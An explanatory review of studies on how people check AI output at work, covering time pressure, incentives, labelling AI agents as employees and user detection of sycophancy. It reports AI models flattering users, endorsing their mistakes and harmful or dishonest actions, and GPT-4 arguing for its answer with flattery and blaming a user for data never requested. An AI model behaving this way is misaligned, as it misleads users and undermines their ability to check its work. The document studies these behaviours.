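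Time pressure lowered accuracy but did not make people use the AI more. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. Those with the deadline opened the chat slightly less often (50% of puzzles against 54%). On puzzles without AI, they were right 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% for those without a deadline. Among people who consulted the AI at least twice, those with the deadline solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the AI was right and only 12.1% when it was wrong.

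The deadline also made rejecting the AI's answer less useful. When people consulted a faulty AI under time pressure, they rejected its answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer in another 13.8%. A worker in a hurry may suspect an error but not have time to correct it.

The third experiment offers more hope. Shaw and Nave paid some of its 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance at a $20 prize, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for participants who had neither pay nor feedback. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 7.8% against 12.4%. Extra suspicion alone would have raised both figures. The formula for discriminability gives

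without pay and feedback: d′ = z(0.200) − z(0.124) = −0.84 − (−1.16) ≈ 0.3

with pay and feedback: d′ = z(0.423) − z(0.078) = −0.19 − (−1.42) ≈ 1.2

This is a large improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones. It shows that many participants could catch the errors but weren't doing so. They still adopted more than half of the wrong answers they consulted.

The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show how much each contributed. Instant feedback is also rare at work. A manager who forwards a bad forecast may not find out for a year, and by then it will be hard to tell whether the AI's review was at fault.

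Ability only partly protected people from the AI's errors. Across the three experiments, those errors did less damage to people who scored higher on a short reasoning test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking, and more damage to people who trusted AI. But in the second experiment, reasoning scores didn't predict whether people followed the AI once they had consulted it.

Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to an AI can be the best policy when it is statistically more accurate than the person using it. In their first experiment, people averaged 71.0% on the puzzles when the AI was right, 31.5% when it was wrong, and about 46% on their own. At those rates, people using an AI that was right half the time would average about 51%. Access to AI would raise accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time, which is less often than people were right on their own. Most AI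 systems that people use at work are probably far more reliable than that. But this calculation counts every error equally, and at work some errors do much more harm than others.

### When a check costs more than it saves

Checking takes time that the worker certainly loses, and it prevents a loss that probably won't happen. In simple terms, a check is worth making when

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, q is the share of errors that the check would catch, L is the cost of an error that gets through and c is the cost of the time. (A fuller version would add the cost of false alarms.)

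The table applies this to the sales manager's forecast. All the numbers are invented. The manager's time is worth €45 an hour, so a 20-minute review costs €15 and one minute re-adding the totals costs €0.75.

| Check | Whose loss | Chance of error | Errors caught | Cost of error | Expected saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | The firm's | 2% | 50% | €2,000 | €20 | €15 |
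| Full review | The manager's own | 2% | 50% | €200 | €2 | €15 |
| Full review, more reliable AI | The firm's | 0.5% | 50% | €2,000 | €5 | €15 |
| Adding up the totals again | The firm's | 0.5% | 100% | €2,000 | €10 | €0.75 |

The firm would want the manager to do the full review, because it saves €20 on average and costs €15. But if an error would cost the manager personally only about €200 in embarrassment and rework, the review isn't worth the manager's 20 minutes. A manager who skips it needn't be lazy or biased, because the manager spends the time and the firm gets most of the benefit.

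With a more reliable AI, the full review is no longer worthwhile even for the firm. Re-adding the totals is still worthwhile, even if the manager counts only personal losses (0.5% × €200 = €1). Likewise, looking up a reference takes only a minute or two, so the time required is a poor excuse for leaving in an invented one.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), one of two theoretical papers that develop this conflict of interest, considers a worker who can hand a task to AI without checking the result. The firm wants this only if the expected value of the AI's work, after allowing for errors, is at least zero. The worker also saves effort, so they will hand over the task even at some expected loss to the firm. If the saved effort is worth €30 to them, for example, they will accept an expected loss of up to €30. The problem grows when the AI's performance is uneven across similar-looking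 tasks, because a good average score then overstates how reliable the AI is in practice.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers as fully rational and finds that tiny differences in checking ability can produce sharply different behaviour. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an employee bears the full €2,000 loss from an error, the chance of an error is 2%, and a review costs €15. The review then pays off only if it catches more than 37.5% of errors, since 2% × 37.5% × €2,000 = €15. An employee who would catch 40% should check every time, while one who would catch 35% should never check. Both rates are well within the range found in experiments. AI could therefore widen the gap between good and poor checkers even if no one has any bias.

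Workers also have to guess the probability of error, and the errors they miss can make them guess too low and undervalue checking. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the manager's reviews catch half of the errors, the manager sees errors in only 1% of outputs. Unless someone reports the others, the manager will reasonably conclude that the error rate is 1%. The full review then seems to save only €10, so it no longer looks worth its €15 cost. But people don't always overestimate a machine's reliability, as Skitka's experiment showed.

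Some survey evidence fits this account. The newsletter Confluence (2026) summarises a survey of 6,000 full-time digital workers by Glean, a company that sells AI software for workplaces. Respondents reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, which included supplying background information, comparing answers, checking important work and fixing mistakes. Among those who used AI, 69% admitted passing on work they couldn't stand behind. That category includes both work they couldn't explain and output they believed was wrong, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people knowingly pass on errors. Self-reports also can't show whether the burden of checking caused this.

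A fact-checking experiment gives more direct evidence that people ration their effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people online judge whether claims were true, with help from AI predictions. People put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The researchers' plan for the second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight claims under each of several information conditions. This lets researchers compare how the same person behaves with different amounts of help.

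Putting less effort into cases where the AI is confident makes sense if its confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, because it is then unlikely to be wrong and the time is better spent elsewhere. The habit is dangerous with a chatbot whose wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones, because the confident errors get the least attention. The faulty AI in Shaw and Nave's study presented its wrong answers confidently.

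Like the radiologists, people in the fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky traced this more to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement than to distrust of the AI. Someone who overrates their quick reading of a claim has little reason to study it closely or to change their mind when the AI disagrees. Making people distrust AI more would not correct that overconfidence.

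The 2025 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* concludes that the best policy is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people AI predictions added almost nothing beyond dividing the cases this way. The policy is a sensible use of limited attention when the goal is accurate fact-checking, but it is less suitable as a safeguard against misaligned behaviour, because nobody would check the cases where a model was confidently wrong or misreported what it had done.

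### Whose mistake is it?

The manager in the table checks too little because most of the loss falls on the firm. People may also check less because they don't feel responsible for the work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a July 2026 paper by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), tested whether the way an AI system is described affects how much people check. HCAMag describes the experiment in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review five documents, such as job descriptions and budgets, that contained deliberate errors. Every manager got the same documents, but some read that they came from an AI tool, some that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and others that they came from a human employee named Alex.

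In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that the researchers surveyed 1,261 managers and got 813 usable responses to the experiment. On average, the differences between the groups were too small to be statistically significant, so the label "AI employee" had little effect on most managers.

Calling the AI an employee instead of a tool did matter among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. Wiles's summary for an MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy seminar (2026) reports that these managers caught 16% fewer errors when the supposed author was an AI employee. This is a relative drop, so a manager who would have caught 50 errors out of 100 would catch about 42. These managers also asked for additional review 44% more often and placed more of the responsibility on the AI.

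Wiles compares the effect to naming a spreadsheet. Someone who makes an error in a spreadsheet thinks of it as their own mistake, but if colleagues call the spreadsheet Steve, the mistake starts to look like Steve's. One manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin. Krass reports that when something goes wrong at that manager's workplace, people say "Kevin made a mistake."

The extra requests for review suggest that these managers were leaving more of the checking to someone else, not simply trusting the AI more. The second review might partly make up for the errors they missed. Suppose that managers catch 50% of the errors in an AI tool's documents and send 30% of the documents to a second reviewer, who catches half of the remaining errors. Together they catch 57.5%. When the AI is labelled an employee, the managers catch 42% and send on about 43% of the documents, and the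 total falls to 54.5%. On these invented figures, the firm pays for considerably more reviewing and still catches fewer errors. The second reviewer would catch even fewer if they assumed that the manager had already read the document carefully.

Cost also affects whether managers ask for another review. Krass reports that 98% of managers in the comparison group asked for one when it was free, but only 45% did when it was costly. A firm can't assume that managers will request a second review just because they like the idea.

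The finding rests on a small part of the sample. If the share of managers with AI agents on their charts was the same among the usable responses, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. According to the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard and colleagues, 2026), the researchers balanced the groups by field, frequency of reviewing and use of AI, but not by whether the manager's organisation listed AI agents on its chart. Chance differences between the groups are therefore more of a concern in this subgroup than in the full sample.

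The experiment also can't show that putting AI agents on the org chart causes managers to check less. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they didn't assign managers to employers at random. Firms that list AI agents as staff may hire different people, or may have had better experiences with AI. The drop in errors caught is a good reason to test the practice further, but it only weakly supports a general rule about what to call an AI system.

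*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that pairing an employee with AI can make the employee appear mainly responsible for the outcome, even when this is unfair. This may be compatible with the previous finding, which concerns how reviewers see their own role rather than how people assign blame within a team. A manager could then feel less responsible for an AI agent's error and still take most of the blame.

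Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This would remove the ambiguity and bring the owner's personal loss closer to the firm's. But it could also discourage owners from reporting an agent's errors, since they would be reporting their own failure. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility* therefore recommends providing safe channels for reporting near misses, treating responsibility as shared, and looking for causes instead of only punishing people.

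### Arguing with the model

A worker who has doubts may take them back to the AI. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo and colleagues analysed what happened when BCG consultants did this with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output.

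When challenged, GPT-4 often argued more strongly for its original answer. At first it added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant pressed further, it offered apologies, flattery and new assurances of effort, but its recommendation stayed the same. After more questions, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and appeals to partnership, such as frequent use of "we". In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then blamed it on financial data that the consultant had supposedly not provided.

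The more common problem may have been that consultants didn't challenge the model at all. Stackpole (2026) reports that the study included 244 consultants. If the 72 who tried to validate the model's output were among them, about 30% of the consultants did so.

Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that the model was already old. He considers the researchers' classification of its arguments, which goes back to ancient Greek rhetoric, equally dated. He also doubts that the task had a correct answer. A business student might reasonably defend an analysis against a professor's criticism, and nobody would call that an attack on the professor's judgement. In his view, a model that defends its work when asked to validate it is imitating what people do.

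His doubt about the correct answer matters most, since defending a sound recommendation isn't a fault. BCG states that the task, which came from a larger experiment with 758 consultants, had a "right" answer, and that the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead people who relied on it completely. But a business case is less clear-cut than an arithmetic puzzle, and some of the model's arguments may have been reasonable. His objection about the model's age also limits how far the findings apply to current systems, which may respond to challenges quite differently.

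The transcripts also can't show how much GPT-4's rhetoric affected the consultants. Measuring that would require a comparison with consultants whose model simply repeated its answer. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the whole arrangement of keeping a human in the loop "is compromised", but transcripts from one model and one task can't support so broad a conclusion.

The study still illustrates why a model's reply to a challenge can be poor evidence. Suppose a manager thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and the model defends 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones when challenged (these figures are invented). If the model defends this answer, the manager's estimate should rise only to about 77%, because the model would probably have defended a wrong answer too. Likewise, if a model gives way whenever a user objects, its retraction doesn't show that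 the original answer was wrong. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as the log of opened files, is a better guide.

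## Do users notice when a model flatters or agrees with them?

The BCG consultants who argued with GPT-4 already doubted its answer, but a model that agrees with its user gives the user little reason to doubt it. In the experiment closest to ordinary work, fewer than a third of participants could describe the difference between a chatbot that endorsed their mistakes and one that corrected them. People notice open flattery more easily, especially when they can compare several replies, but quiet agreement can make a model seem more genuine.

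### Two chatbots and a debugging task

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicted which people had high incomes and one that predicted the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each. The students knew the basics of machine learning but weren't experts, much like junior staff working slightly beyond their competence.

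Each student repaired one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each. The order varied between students. Before opening the chat, they wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, and the researchers encouraged them to share those ideas with the chatbot. Nobody told them that the two chatbots behaved differently.

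Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and worked in two steps. First, a hidden model that had information about the planted errors listed what the student seemed to believe and to have misunderstood, based on the student's message. A second model received the list and wrote the reply. In the sycophantic version, this second model was told to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to correct the student or hint at a better idea. The other version had no such instructions, and receiving the list was enough to make it correct the misunderstandings.

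For example, a student might think that the wine program fitted its training data too closely, when it actually fitted the data too loosely. The sycophantic chatbot was designed to agree and help with the wrong repair, while the other chatbot would tend to point out the mistake.

Bo and colleagues checked the design with 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 that didn't. A separate model, GPT-4o, compared the replies, which were not labelled by chatbot. For the questions with a misconception, it rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating in 90% of comparisons and the other chatbot more accurate in 68%. For the remaining questions, the chatbots did not differ significantly on either measure.

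This pattern helps explain why sycophancy is hard to notice. The two chatbots respond differently mainly when users are wrong, but those users don't know they are wrong, so the sycophantic chatbot's agreement seems deserved.

The researchers measured the repairs with the F1 score, which combines how many of the real cases a program finds with how often its positive predictions are correct. They then calculated

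relative improvement = (student's score − starting score) ÷ (fully repaired score − starting score)

so 0% means no progress and 100% means a full repair. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, and the 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement at all.

Despite this gap, the students did not rate the chatbots significantly differently on how helpful, reliable or enjoyable they were. They did sense some of the consequences, rating the less sycophantic chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas. They also felt more engaged with that chatbot and thought they had improved the program more when using it.

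In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots. Seven of the 24 described something related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. Five mentioned other features, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. The other 12 said they had noticed no difference.

Some students attributed the chatbot's behaviour to how they had used it. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Even a student who noticed that one chatbot "just validated my ideas" added that their prompting might have caused this.

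When the interviewers asked about chatbots in everyday use, 12 students described them giving inconsistent answers in an effort to agree. Eight of those 12 were not among the seven who had just noticed this behaviour in the experiment, according to the participant numbers that Bo and colleagues report. So students who knew that chatbots flatter people did not always recognise it when a chatbot agreed with their own ideas.

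Neither knowledge of machine learning nor regular use of AI predicted who noticed. But only seven students noticed, so the analysis could have detected only a very strong relationship and is weak evidence that experience doesn't help. Regular users did seem to resist better, since the sycophantic chatbot did less harm to the accuracy of their beliefs about the program, even though they were no more likely to say what was wrong with the chatbot.

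Seven out of 24 is 29%, but the sample is so small that a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%. The students were all aged 20 to 23 and from the same institution. Experienced staff might do better on familiar work, although the results for tutors and radiologists suggest this would depend on how well they knew the specific task.

Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the figure. More time with each chatbot might have helped students notice differences, and some thought of differences only after the interviewer pressed them. On the other hand, the students had just used two contrasting chatbots, and the interviewer asked them directly about differences. A sales manager with one assistant has neither advantage. The sycophancy may also have been stronger than in ordinary products, which should have made it easier to notice. No group used two identical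 chatbots, so the experiment can't show how many people would have described a difference that wasn't there.

### Advice about personal conflicts

An expert could have told the students that their ideas about the code were wrong. Advice about a quarrel is harder to check, because there may be no agreed answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

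They first measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions. Some of these actions involved work, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

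Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did overall. For general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, and the models' rate was 48% higher. These increases seem to be in percentage points, since the reported differences of 48, 51 and 47 average about 49. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests.

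The researchers tested these models between March and August 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. The results of the experiments on users depend less on the model's age, because the researchers controlled which side the AI took.

In two of three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people had a live chat about a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, people whose AI had taken their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

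Stanford University (2026) reports that participants considered the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI objective at the same rate, which suggests that they couldn't tell when an AI was overly agreeable. The evidence in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025) came from written comments, in which people who had used the sycophantic AI called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as people who had used the non-sycophantic one.

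This is weaker evidence than a test of detection, because each person used only one AI and nobody asked them whether it agreed too readily. In the live chat, the comparison model was also one-sided, because its instructions were to find the user's behaviour unacceptable. People who called it objective were mistaken too, so the equal rates may mean that people tend to assume an AI is objective whichever side it takes.

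According to the preprint, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again for similar questions. They also trusted its competence and honesty more. So people responded to the difference between the two models, but they took agreement as a sign of a better adviser.

Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". His distinction fits the debugging experiment, in which students could describe sycophancy in other chatbots and still miss it in the one that had misled them.

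In one of the experiments with written dilemmas, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Noticing bias may therefore protect people from it, but the researchers didn't assign people to see the adviser as objective, so some may have called it objective because they already agreed with the reply. Telling people that the reply came from an AI instead of a person didn't significantly change its influence.

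All three experiments dealt with personal conflict, so they are most relevant when a manager asks an assistant which of two colleagues was right in an argument. They are weaker evidence about the sales forecast, because the manager can compare the AI's praise with the figures.

### Open praise and quiet agreement

Praise and agreement often come together, but people react to them differently. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) separated the two in an experiment with 224 people in the United States. Participants discussed driverless cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for about six minutes. The chatbot gave a balanced overview and then asked for their opinion. After that, it argued only for the participant's side in half of the conversations and kept presenting both sides in the rest. Within each half, it praised some participants warmly and used a neutral, professional tone with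 others.

Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7. A low score meant its replies felt artificial or insincere, or that it seemed to be pretending in order to please users.

| Chatbot's tone | Adopted the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with people made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also praised them, but when its tone was neutral, agreeing made it seem more authentic than giving a balanced view. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun concludes that people can often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to detect subtle changes of opinion in a neutral tone.

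The effect was small. The standard error of each average was about 0.2 points, so neither row of the table shows a reliable difference on its own, but there is statistical evidence that the two rows differ from each other. Authenticity ratings also don't directly measure detection, since someone could notice that a chatbot had changed its position to match theirs and still consider the change sincere.

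Another set of ratings comes closer to measuring detection. Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as that the chatbot seemed to adjust its opinions to match theirs. The average rating was 4.58 out of 7 for chatbots that did so and 4.01 for chatbots that never changed position. The gap is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on which published statistics one uses. If these ratings reflect how strongly each person suspected the chatbot of adapting, the gap is comparable to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4, which is about as poor as people's ability to spot wrong advice about used cars. Sun and Wang had deliberately made the differences between the chatbots as large as they could.

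The participants' comments show why praise can reveal that a model is sycophantic. Among people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, which is nearly half of the group if the four groups were about equal in size. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously.

By contrast, a man whose chatbot agreed with him in a neutral tone thought it agreed because he was making good points. Some of the debugging students had similarly blamed the sycophantic chatbot's poor help on their own questions. These people all attributed the chatbot's behaviour to something they had done, so they had little reason to suspect its design.

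On average, participants were more irritated and looked harder for flaws when the chatbot kept presenting both sides than when it adopted their view. Users who treat annoyance as a warning sign would therefore tend to examine balanced replies more closely than sycophantic ones.

Even when people see through a model's manner, the model may influence them just as much. In one experiment with written dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues compared warm, humanlike replies with neutral, machinelike ones. The warm style reduced the extra moral trust people gave sycophantic replies, which resembles Sun and Wang's result. But sycophancy changed people's view of who was right by about the same amount in either style.

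Less obvious sycophancy may therefore be more dangerous for the sales manager. If the assistant calls the forecast brilliant and thanks the manager for giving up a weekend, the manager may discount the praise. But "the growth assumption is consistent with the company's objectives" reads like analysis, even though it only repeats the manager's view.

### How suspicious users test a model

Some users notice sycophancy and have devised ways to check for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts dated July to December 2025, and about 140,000 comments, from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members.

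Many users recognised sycophancy by its wording, such as an opening that called an ordinary question "fantastic". Others tested for it. One person who used ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately submitted weak business ideas and found that it supported every one. Some posed as somebody else to see whether the verdict would change. Others gave the same prompt to several models, compared ChatGPT's answer with books or search results, or rephrased a question and looked for contradictions.

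A good way for users to catch undeserved praise is to submit work they know is bad. They should include some good work too, because a model that criticised everything would pass a test that used only bad work.

The advantage of reversing the framing is that the user doesn't need to know the right answer. Suppose the sales manager starts two new chats. In one, the manager presents the forecast as their own and says that 40% growth seems achievable. In the other, the manager says that a colleague wrote it and that 40% seems far too high. If the assistant agrees both times, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, and neither is much use as a review. Repeating the test a few times helps, since a model's answers can also vary by chance. The test can still miss omissions, because an assistant that overlooks the growth rate in both chats will look consistent.

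When different models give conflicting answers, users can tell that something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which model is wrong. The more critical answer isn't necessarily the more accurate one. If the answers agree, they may all rest on the same mistaken assumption in the user's prompt.

Some users tried to prevent sycophancy by telling the model to challenge their reasoning, or by writing in a colder, more technical tone. Users who tell the model to look for flaws are at least asking for the scrutiny that sycophantic answers lack. Given Sun and Wang's results, asking only for fewer compliments might backfire, because the model could keep agreeing without the praise that would have made the user suspicious.

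The Reddit posts can't show how many users detect sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 terms drawn from research on sycophancy, such as "flattery" and "uncritical", so the sample over-represents people who had already noticed it. Someone who believed the model's praise would have had no reason to write such a post. The forum's members also tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than AI users in general.

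The percentages in the paper can't serve as rough estimates either. Noshin and colleagues report, for example, that about 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. They got such figures by counting words in the collected posts, and their search terms also included general words such as "letter", "press" and "conversation". The 8% is therefore a share of a mixed collection of posts, not of ChatGPT users. The researchers also couldn't check whether the users who complained were right without the original chats and the work that the model had praised, which they didn't have.

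Some people in the posts noticed the flattery only after it had affected them. ChatGPT had convinced one user that a project would succeed. When the user learned that others believed the model was intentionally designed to please, they lost confidence in the project and gave it up. Such a late discovery can lead to another mistake, because unreliable praise isn't evidence that the work is bad.

### Is it easier to see from the outside?

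People might judge sycophancy better when a model flatters somebody else. An observer has less reason to want the praise to be true and isn't busy with the task. Ye, Kraut and Rathje report that people miss sycophancy in their own chats, which fits this idea.

Yu and Rau (2026) come closest to studying observers at work in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. They analysed 502 responses to a questionnaire about work conflicts and 501 to one about personal conflicts. Participants read invented conflicts, each with an AI reply at one of five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic or hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply gave polite, limited support, while a hyper-sycophantic one endorsed everything the user thought and praised them lavishly.

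Participants rated each reply on six statements, including "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear." They rated replies as more sycophantic as the AI's actual sycophancy increased, with an especially large jump between affirmative and sycophantic replies. They trusted the AI most and saw it as most competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative. Both ratings fell when it became sycophantic, most clearly in work conflicts and disputes about tasks.

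This seems to contradict the experiments in which people trusted the sycophantic model more. Being an observer can't fully explain the difference. In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people also judged replies to an invented conflict, and in the one the preprint reports, they still trusted the sycophantic reply more and rated it higher in quality. The table shows some other differences between the studies.

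| Study | Whose problem? | What could people compare? | Response to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Their own ideas about a task | Two chatbots | 7 of 24 described it |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Their own conflict | Nothing, one AI each | More trust |
| Cheng and colleagues, written dilemma | An imagined conflict | Nothing, one reply each | More trust |
| Sun and Wang | Their own opinion | Nothing, one chatbot each | Less authentic with praise, more authentic without it |
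| Yu and Rau | An imagined conflict | A series of replies | Higher sycophancy ratings, less trust |

Yu and Rau's participants could compare replies that ranged from critical to gushing, and the questions named the fault to look for. The most sycophantic replies also contained the kind of open flattery that made people suspicious in Sun and Wang's experiment. Any of these could have made sycophancy easier to spot. Comparison alone is probably not enough, because the debugging students used two chatbots and most still missed the difference. But they were working on a difficult problem and had already committed to an explanation of it.

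Yu and Rau's participants weren't pure observers, either. They judged somebody else's conflict, but responded to statements about whether the AI was trying to please "me". In a direct test, researchers would show the same reply to the person who had asked for it and to a stranger, and ask both the same questions. None of these five studies did that, so the observer's advantage is plausible but unproven.

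The replies in the five-level study differed in how strongly they supported the user, but the study did not test whether participants could tell deserved support from undeserved support. One of the six statements they rated was simply that the reply matched the user's point of view, which would also be true of a sound reply to a user who was right. Participants may have been good at recognising strong support but not at judging whether the user deserved it.

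## Does unnoticed agreement make people's work worse?

Unnoticed agreement sometimes makes people's work worse. Students who debugged programs with a sycophantic chatbot made almost no progress, and people trying to work out a hidden rule did badly when an AI gave them examples that fitted their guesses. But across a much wider range of decisions, people did slightly better after talking to an ordinary, mildly sycophantic model than without AI. The results differ largely because the experiments compared the agreeable AI with different things, and because people depended on the AI for evidence more in some experiments than in others.

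### Examples that fit the guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. A person sees the numbers 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. Testing 8-10-12 can't expose the mistake because it fits both the guess and the rule, while a sequence such as 14-6-38 can because it fits only the rule.

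The experiment had 557 online participants. Each started with the sequence 2-4-6, told an AI agent their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.1, then gave them a new sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The groups differed in how the agent chose its sequences.

| Sequences the agent gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
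|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, free to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary model. People who used the ordinary model did about as badly as those whose model was instructed to confirm every guess, and both groups ended up more confident than they started.

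In a fifth group, the agent was told to make people feel intelligent and correct but was given no instructions about choosing sequences. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so praise wasn't the main problem. Showing people sequences that contradicted their guess wasn't the best remedy either, because they could move from one wrong rule to another. For example, 2-8-14 disproves "up by two" but still fits "up by the same amount each time".

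More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose agent confirmed their guesses. Even if none of the dropouts had found the rule, the random group's success rate would still have been roughly a quarter.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically that this can happen to people who reason well. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

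belief in a rule after an example ∝ (chance of that example under the rule) × (belief in the rule before)

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the numbers go no higher than 20 and only two rules are possible. "Even numbers going up by two" allows 8 sequences, and "any three even numbers" allows 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10). After seeing 2-4-6, 100 people each think the first rule is 60% likely. When the agent asks for a guess, 60 name the first rule and 40 name the second, which is the correct rule.

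An agreeable agent shows 8-10-12 to the 60 people who named the first rule. They assume the agent picked the sequence at random from all those the true rule allows. The chance of seeing 8-10-12 would then be 1 in 8 under their rule and 1 in 1,000 under the other, so the odds they give their rule rise from 1.5 to 1 to 187.5 to 1, which makes them 99.5% sure of it. The other 40 see random even numbers, which nearly always rule out "up by two", so they become sure of the correct rule. Almost everyone is now certain, but about 60 of the 100 are wrong. An unbiased agent would have shown random even numbers to all 100, and about 99 of them would have ended up with the correct rule.

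These people are wrong only about how the agent chose its example. Real participants also gained confidence, but far less.

The sales manager could make the same mistake even if everything the assistant said was true. If the manager asked whether 40% growth is achievable, the assistant might list four companies that achieved it. The manager could check all four and find every figure correct, but the list would still be misleading if it left out the many companies that had planned for such growth and fallen short.

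The puzzle is abstract, though, and the typical participant spent about five minutes on it with nothing at stake. Participants could also get evidence only from the agent, whereas the manager has years of sales records. Because every group used some version of the AI, the experiment can't show whether the ordinary model was worse than no help.

### Thirty decisions, with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a comparison without AI. In their study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings, dividing a budget and sharing money with a stranger. For each decision, people indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to an AI assistant for about three minutes. In some conversations the assistant imitated ChatGPT's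 ordinary style, and in others it had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet conversations with it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 without AI. If people had taken the assistant's considerations at face value, they should have moved further apart. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that a sycophantic AI would widen the gap.

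Moving closer together isn't always an improvement, because people can converge on the same mistake. Many of the decisions, such as how much to give a stranger, also had no right answer. The better evidence of benefit comes from tasks with a right answer, where talking to the ordinary assistant improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

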